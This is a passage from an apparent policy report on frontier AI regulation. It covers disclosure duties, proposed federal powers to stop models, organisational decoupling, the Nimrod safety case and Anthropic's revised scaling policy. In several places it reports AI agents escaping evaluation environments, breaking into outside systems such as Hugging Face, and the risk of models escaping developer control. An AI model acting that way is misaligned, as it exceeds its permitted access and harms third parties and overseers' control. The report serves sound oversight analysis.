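The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The comparison is rough because a company could commit several violations in California, and the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum.

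The Commission may also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it can be fined. This power works as a stop order in most cases, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model in the EU.

China comes closer to requiring approval. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services for the public in China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing rule, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews large models, and providers wait for it to accept their filing before a public launch.

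That practice functions as a veto, but its purpose mostly differs from that of the American laws, which focus on catastrophic risk. The measures deal heavily with political content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. They exempt research and development that does not offer a service to the public in China, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through this review.

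### Proposals in Congress

None of the following federal proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Most would give someone the power to stop a model, which the state laws do not.

| Proposal | State in late November 2026 | Who would explain what to whom | Who could block or stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Developers would report incidents, assess safety and undergo independent audits | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
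| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Operators would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft shared with members of Congress | Developers would publish safety plans and report incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would review them | A federal judge, if the department asked |
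| Senate draft | Under negotiation when reported in September, with no published text | Negotiators disagreed about who should test models | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Executives would certify safety every quarter, and companies would demonstrate it in government tests | Federal authorities, by refusing approval or ordering a shutdown |
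| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | A future federal agency would oversee developers | Congress itself, through a ban and a pause |

The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It has 11 bipartisan co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could apply to a model still in training, so the Secretary could block a release as well as end one.

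Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would grant a similar power. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, reports that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Depending on how the bill defined a breach, a company could be liable for unsafe conduct even if its reports were accurate.

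Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before suspending a model. According to Baker Botts, the risk justifying a suspension must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model.

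The differences matter most when time is short. Suppose the Commerce Department receives a worrying test result on Friday about a model due for release on Monday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could sign an order over the weekend. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the release, and the company would have to sue to undo the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge by Monday, or the company would release the model. A judge shown strong evidence might act within hours, and the result could be the same. If the only evidence were one ambiguous test, the result would probably differ, and the rule about who must go to court would decide whether the public used the model in the meantime.

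The court requirement would also protect companies from arbitrary orders. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after the Fable 5 episode, but other developers, and anyone who distrusts whichever administration is in power, could want it too.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu, a Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends.

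Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would fit such a case better because it also covers internal use.

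Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the only proposal in the table with a true veto. Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities and need federal approval before release. Inspectors could also trigger an emergency shutdown directly. Executives who signed false safety certifications could be prosecuted for perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not yet define an "AI company", so it is unclear exactly which companies would need a charter. The licensing bill that Wilkins describes would also require developers to get permission before beginning certain work.

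The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. This is a prohibition, since no official would decide individual developers' cases. Its scope would depend on the definition of superintelligence, which includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. If either ability alone were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

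Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, also plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. The bill would go furthest in penalizing unsafe conduct, because employees could not have the company take the penalty for them.

Some federal bills would also override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep more protective state laws, but she had not published the bill text. Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would also override some state laws. Congress could therefore create a power to stop models while reducing the explanations developers owe the states. That would be worthwhile only if the federal reporting duties were at least as good.

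### How the powers are distributed

None of the six American and European laws in force or yet to take effect contains a true veto. The EU AI Act is the only one of the six that lets an overseer order a model off the market and that penalizes a developer for failing to control the danger. The three state laws on developers penalize them for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements and not following their own plans. China's filing system is the only enacted arrangement that works as a veto, because of the regulator's practice more than the wording of the rules.

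In the United States, the power to prohibit unreasonably risky releases was left out deliberately. Legislatures in California and New York both passed a ban on such releases, but the governor's intervention removed it in both states. The duties to publish and report were easier to agree on, probably because they burdened companies less and did not require defining acceptable risk.

Federal legislators have become more willing to consider stopping a model, but four of the six proposals in the second table, as reported, would still let a release go ahead unless someone intervenes. An official with the power to intervene can prevent harm only if she learns of the danger in time. Under the state laws, the public report on a new model may come out at the same time as the model, so any earlier warning would have to come from the internal-use summaries, a whistleblower or an outside evaluator.

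## How a duty to explain changes conduct

The state laws let the company decide whether to release a model, so the duty to explain has to work through people who can influence that decision. They may be the company's own staff or outsiders whose reaction the company cares about.

### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book on laws that make organisations publish facts about their products and practices, describe disclosure as working through an "action cycle". People who use the information change what they buy, where they work or how they vote, and the organisation then changes its conduct in response. For an AI developer the cycle has five steps:

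1. The developer discloses something true and relevant.
2. Somebody reads it and understands it.
3. That reader acts on it.
4. The developer notices and works out what prompted the reaction.
5. The developer changes its conduct, and not just its document.

A disclosure law usually requires only the first step. If each of the five steps happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps aren't independent. A company may fix a problem before publishing anything if it expects attentive readers, or put little effort into the report if it expects none.

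Under the eighteen policies that *Full Disclosure* covers, the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. The Transparency Policy Project, which the book's three authors direct, also lists readers' cognitive limits, companies that game the system, and a lack of real choice as problems.

Reports on frontier AI are already difficult to read. A report on a new model can run to more than a hundred pages, and it takes a virologist to judge whether a virology test was hard enough. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first settle who a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. They point to Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which the company writes for governments, security teams and rival developers. A security team that reads about an attack can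 look for the same attack on its own network, but it is much less clear what the reader of a general safety report should do next.

The third step is probably the weakest for catastrophic risk. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a customer who leaves an AI developer because its virus filters are poor gives up a useful product and hardly changes her own chance of dying in a pandemic. Almost all the benefit goes to other people. The action cycle relies heavily on customers' self-interest, which therefore can't be expected to put much pressure on developers here, so the readers who matter most are likely to be officials, employees and investors.

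Even if some customers leave, the developer may blame its prices. If it correctly blames its safety report, it can strengthen the filters, but it can also choose an easier test or write a vaguer report next time.

### Disclosure laws in other fields

Restaurant hygiene grades ought to be an easy case for the action cycle, because customers can understand a grade at a glance and eat elsewhere if it is poor. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades, based on health inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

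The finding about illness has not held up well. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it with more hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The researchers found the same apparent improvement in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores is a separate result, and it doesn't establish that fewer people fell ill. AI developers could likewise do better on the tests they publish without making a catastrophe less likely.

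The US Toxics Release Inventory records something closer to the harm itself, which is how much of each listed chemical a factory releases every year. A 1986 law requires factories to report these amounts. The government can fine those that don't, but this law does not limit the releases. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, which suggests that investors read them. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

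It is hard to say how much of that fall the inventory caused, because other pollution rules tightened in the same years and every factory above the threshold had to report, which left no good comparison group. The factories also estimated their own figures. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later checked the reports against air monitors and found that concentrations of some chemicals had not fallen as the reports implied. Still, the inventory gave a figure in pounds for each chemical at each site, so readers could compare factories and years. There is no equivalent unit for the risk that a frontier AI model helps someone make a pathogen.

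Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 asks for prose. A company with turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what it has done to keep slavery out of its supply chains, and it may lawfully state that it has done nothing. The Act has no fine for publishing nothing. The government can ask a court to order a statement, but it had not done so when an independent review reported in 2019. The review put the share of eligible companies that were not complying at all at around 40%. Many of these companies never took the first step of the cycle, so readers had nothing to act on. (Statements that companies do publish can also become empty formalities, which is a separate problem.)

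The reporting of clinical trials shows that a legal penalty may not be enough to make people comply. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public registry within a year of completion, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, analysed monthly registry data from March 2018 to September 2019. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time, and about one in three had no results at all. Compliance wasn't improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought the likely reason was a lack of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

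Drug companies complied more often than universities, hospitals and government bodies, plausibly because a drug company deals with the FDA constantly and wants its goodwill, while a university may have nobody responsible for posting results. A University of Oxford news release includes a related suggestion that institutions appoint a senior "transparency officer" and count complete reporting in academics' evaluations.

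How well disclosure works seems to depend more on whether a missing or bad report soon has consequences for someone than on whether the law provides for fines. The toxics and clinical trial laws both provided for fines, but such a report moved the share price of a factory's owner within a day, while universities faced almost no consequences for years. State AI laws are too new for developers to know which of these cases they will resemble.

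### Explaining as a check inside the company

A duty to explain could also change a decision before any outsider reads the explanation. An engineer who has to write down why a model's filters are good enough may discover while writing that she can't justify them. This effect doesn't depend on most of the action cycle, so it is attractive where outside readers are weak.

Psychologists have tested many times whether a duty to explain changes people's judgements, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody. In one of Philip Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s, people read evidence from a murder case and judged the defendant's guilt. Those who expected no questions gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. People told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake, but those told only after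 reading did.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. It helps if people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and if they don't know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the result. People who know the audience's view tend to shift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right.

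By this standard, the timing of the AI laws is mixed. California's report on a new model is due at release, when the company has probably promised the launch to customers and spent heavily on the model. In the example of the Monday release, the staff writing the report on Friday have a strong incentive to defend the decision. A safety framework is more promising because the company writes it before knowing how a particular model will score. The quarterly summaries on internal use could also arrive early enough to matter, depending on when the company commits to a launch.

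The effect of a duty to explain also depends on the audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which real staff from several agencies took part. Accountability could lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, but it could also push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. A safety team that reports to executives with a launch date may likewise write for those executives, even if the report is addressed to someone else.

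The laboratory evidence doesn't apply directly to a company. In most experiments, the person who makes the judgement also expects to defend it. In an AI company, safety staff may write the report, lawyers may edit it and the chief executive may decide on the release. Writing the report might improve the safety staff's thinking without affecting the decision. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the executive who approves a release to sign the explanation and answer questions about it, though the signature would have little effect if she could sign after deciding.

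### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

No good study has yet tested whether disclosure makes AI developers safer, but there is better evidence on how much they disclose. A team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This third edition was still the latest when Exame covered it in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

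Neither the apparent rise in the averages in 2024 nor the apparent collapse in 2025 is a like-for-like comparison. In 2024 the team kept the same indicators but began asking companies to submit reports, which let the companies disclose facts that had not been public. In 2025 it rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same and 55 were new. The set of companies also changed.

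Some of the decline is probably still real. The team asked 19 companies for reports in 2024 and 14 agreed, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Of the nine companies that appear in both editions, seven lost points, including Meta (29 points) and OpenAI (14). A few stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

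In 2024, companies responded to direct questions by making new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, and some set up internal processes for producing the reports. In 2025 the team sent each company its draft score, and the replies raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average. The team got these answers without any power to punish, which fits Bovens's view that exposure can be a consequence in itself. But companies could also ignore the request, and in 2025 most of those contacted declined to submit a report.

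The pattern across companies partly fits the action cycle. Companies that mainly sell to businesses took the top three places. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy than members of the public do, although Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mostly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

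For catastrophic risk, the details are more useful than the averages. Companies often publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but many don't describe the methods well enough for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer. The index measures openness, not safety, so a developer could score 100 with a dangerous model. It also scored models current in May 2025, before California's Act took effect in January 2026, so it can't show whether the Act has improved anything.

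### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that it informs later laws, which it can do even if customers never read safety reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that legislators who regulate early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's Act is meant to avoid this dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the claims, and legislators use the findings to write later laws. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid out the approach before the Act passed.

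Suppose five developers test whether their models help amateurs culture a virus, and each uses a different method. After a year, officials might find that two of the methods missed dangers that showed up later. They could then require one of the other three. If the legislature had picked a method at the start, it might have chosen a bad one and taken years to replace it. The Act allows for this kind of learning by directing the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* describes the Act's measures as "evidence-generating transparency" (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

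*Trust but Verify* doesn't present this as sufficient. It argues that the Act should not be the final step, that California must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Some of its writers have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the outcome, one at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

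The "verify" half is less developed. California officials have no clear right under the Act to ask a developer follow-up questions, and the index suggests that outsiders often can't reproduce the published tests. If companies choose what to measure and nobody can check the results, a legislature may learn from a year of reports mostly what the companies already believed.

A first test came on 18 November 2026, when Governor Newsom released recommendations for binding rules less than eleven months after the Act took effect. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. Supporters of disclosure first can fairly point out that California moved from reports to proposed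 standards in under a year and now knows more about what the standards should cover.

The Act's reports probably didn't produce the evidence, though. The governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face would presumably have disclosed the attack without any AI law. Voluntary disclosure also contributed. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that OpenAI published six further incidents in September, in the same week that Newsom ordered state agencies to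 draft the recommendations. Confidential reports to the state may also have contributed in ways outsiders can't see.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The evidence-first approach depends on warnings like this one, which was serious enough to prompt a governor to respond but killed nobody. Cyberattacks may well keep providing such warnings, since agents can break into many systems before one break-in is disastrous. An engineered pandemic might come without a smaller one first. In that case, the useful evidence would have to come from tests, about which little is currently disclosed.

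The other difficulty is delay. The clinical trials law passed in 2007, its detailed rule took effect in 2017, and the first full study of compliance under that rule appeared in 2020. California is moving far faster, but its legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December. If they passed one in September 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after the current Act did.

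Frontier AI changes a lot in two years. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively zero in February. Claude "leads" a task when it takes it from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviews the work. This is Anthropic's own measure, but even a much slower rise would make evidence from early 2026 a poor guide to the models of 2028. The Transparency Index has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its latest edition scored Anthropic's Claude 4. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by November 2026 the company's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an independent ranking.

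Rapid change is also a reason to avoid writing detailed rules early, but it doesn't justify waiting for a legislature to study each round of reports. A legislature could require disclosure and, in the same law, let a regulator tighten the required tests or order a pause when the disclosures reveal a specified danger. An official who read a worrying report in March could then act on it that month instead of waiting for a new law.

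## When disclosure becomes a formality

Officials can act on a company's concerns about its models only if the company reports them. A company can publish every document the law requires, on time and without false statements, while the people who build and release its models work much as they did before. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its actual work "decoupling", and their research suggests that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

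### Why organisations adopt procedures they don't use

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations kept producing more charts and rulebooks when researchers kept finding that they did not run according to them. They argued that outsiders reward an organisation for having the departments, policies and programmes they expect of a respectable one. A company with a safety department looks prudent to courts and investors, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

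Daily work often conflicts with these procedures, and close inspection would only create a public record of the conflicts. Managers therefore tend to keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and turn inspection into a ceremony. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore data on cure rates. Staff assume that their colleagues act in good faith. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this, because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking the work.

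Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to depend more on such appearances where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case, because a developer with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones will both report no catastrophe in almost every year.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, similarly argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure without finding out whether anyone resolves the complaints. Organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers, which only checks compliance, could also become a formality.

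*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. In the Monday release example, suppose the company's framework promises an outside test of whether the model can help an amateur culture a virus. If the company skips the test, its practice departs from its policy. If it runs the test faithfully, but the test consists of multiple-choice questions that reveal little about laboratory work, it has followed its policy without serving the policy's purpose.

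State penalties for broken plans can apply when a company skips a promised test, but not when it runs a useless one. Stricter enforcement could make useless tests more common, because a company that fears a penalty will prefer promises that are easy to keep and easy to prove it has kept. Bromley and Powell think this gap between means and ends is now more common and more consequential than the failure to carry out plans. They expect organisations with this problem to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals.

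### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. In the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Designers had created the danger in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

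The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third phase by 2005, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was among them. For many of the open hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

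Either of the other two organisations could have discovered this by reading the reports. The ministry's team had handed the project to a fairly junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "tolerable". A similar duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

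Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork, and each organisation took comfort from the others' involvement, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. The ministry was also under heavy pressure to meet a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

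He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. This is a hindsight judgement about one aircraft, but it is persuasive because the hazard had already been recorded and numbered, so finding it took no unusual foresight.

The ministry's team failed to follow its own safety plan, so this was partly a gap between policy and practice. Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms of military safety cases also describe a gap between means and ends. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked process rather than substance. He notes that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

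Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to keep them but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

### Safety documents at AI companies

AI developers mostly write their own safety reports, so they already follow part of this advice. But in the air force, writing safety cases in-house involved crews who would die if the case was wrong. An AI developer's staff face roughly the same danger from an engineered pathogen as everyone else, and their employer earns money by releasing models. Writing in-house therefore does less to make a developer's report honest.

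The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" has a closer parallel in AI. Each model a company releases without disaster makes it easier to assume that the next one will be fine, even if it is much more capable. Warning signs can also become routine. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the problem, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had these records, but apparently nobody had searched them for break-ins.

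Few researchers have compared AI developers' promises with their conduct. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The companies earned a little over half of the available points on average, and 11 scored zero on protecting model weights. But the scores were based only on what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero there.

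Researchers could do better by following Brandtner (2021), which compared nonprofit organisations' survey answers about how they were managed with five million words from their websites. Outside evaluation curbed exaggeration, though mismatches remained frequent. Ratings also led organisations to play down practices they had, so a mismatch does not always mean exaggeration. A similar study of AI developers would need their internal records, which the European Commission can demand but academics cannot.

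The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared to set up institutions than to verify compliance.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also close the gap between its promises and its conduct by changing the promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was a little softer and said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities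 outran safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out.
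- Governments, especially the US federal government, had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped.
- Some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

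The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A public roadmap sets nonbinding safety goals on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic also promises to report every three to six months on its models' risks and any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must review the report with little or no redaction. In February the company said its current models did not yet require such a review.

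These reasons are open to serious objections. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that it might not manage the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. A pause puts a company at a disadvantage because its competitors keep going, so a pledge that lapses when they do gives little protection. Ambiguous tests also seem a better argument for pausing than for dropping the pledge, though Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. And because the roadmap's goals are not binding, outsiders who are disappointed by slow progress cannot call it a breach.

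Still, keeping the old pledge might have been worse if Anthropic no longer meant to honour it. The company says it could have defined the later safeguards so that compliance was easy, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have created a gap between means and ends that was much harder for outsiders to see than an open retreat. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that a company pausing alone could lose its position without making the world safer.

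The rewrite shows a flaw in oversight that checks only whether a company's conduct matches its document. By that measure, Anthropic's compliance improved in February because it had fewer promises it could break. Anthropic also says it meets the legal requirements through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California's penalty for breaking a framework may not apply to the roadmap. Any company in this position has a reason to put cautious promises in the document the state can enforce and ambitious ones elsewhere.

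The promises also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, whereas the first revision, in 2024, took 13 months. This could be the constant reform that Bromley and Powell describe, or the company could be learning quickly. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so a patient reader can at least see whether each change tightens or loosens a commitment.

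### Signs of real compliance

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to back their claims of control with a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

Suppose a virologist at the company objects on Thursday that the virus test was too easy. The company runs a harder one, finds a weakness in its filters and delays Monday's release by two weeks. If the company recorded her objection before it decided, an official can trace the steps from the objection to the new date. That record is much better evidence that disclosure is more than a formality than another hundred pages of test results would be, because the company gave up its planned release date.

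A count of changed decisions can mislead, though. A low number could mean that staff prepared well or that managers ignore objections, and a company could inflate the number by granting trivial requests. Officials would need to read some of the cases and ask what the company gave up to make each change. They should also review objections that managers overruled and check whether the objector's pay or promotion depended on the release.

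The Nimrod case suggests some cheaper checks:

- The report lists unsolved problems, each with an owner and a deadline. Anyone who had counted the Nimrod's open hazards would have known that the work was unfinished.
- The people who run the tests and monitor the model know the document and recognize their own work in it.
- The executive who signed the document can explain its most serious hazard without help.
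- The company reopens the document after an incident, including an incident at another company.

These checks show whether people use the document to make decisions. This is a lower standard than proving that a model is safe, but the Nimrod safety case would have failed it.

An overseer who finds a gap between a company's policy and its practice also needs to know the cause. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged without being planned. A fine may deter deliberate gaps. If a gap emerged because a safety team and a product team stopped coordinating, giving one person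 responsibility for both is probably more useful.

### Whether formality can turn into practice

Formal compliance may still be worth having, because it can become real compliance. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, but they noted that people who publicly commit to a procedure often work behind the scenes to make it succeed. A written framework also helps employees who already care about safety. An engineer who wants to delay a launch has a better chance if she can cite a commitment her chief executive signed.

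Anthropic's account of its policy gives this argument some support. The company says it built better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. Parts of Anthropic's originally voluntary policy are now law.

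Anthropic's account needs to be read with caution because the company is assessing itself, and Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to copy one another's frameworks even if nobody used them. The filters are better evidence because they change what the company does. But Anthropic says it could introduce those safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and it dropped the pledge to pause when it expected later safeguards to be much harder. This suggests that a company can put a formal promise into practice while doing so is manageable, but that harder promises, which may matter most for preventing a catastrophe, need outside enforcement.

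## Comply-or-explain rules

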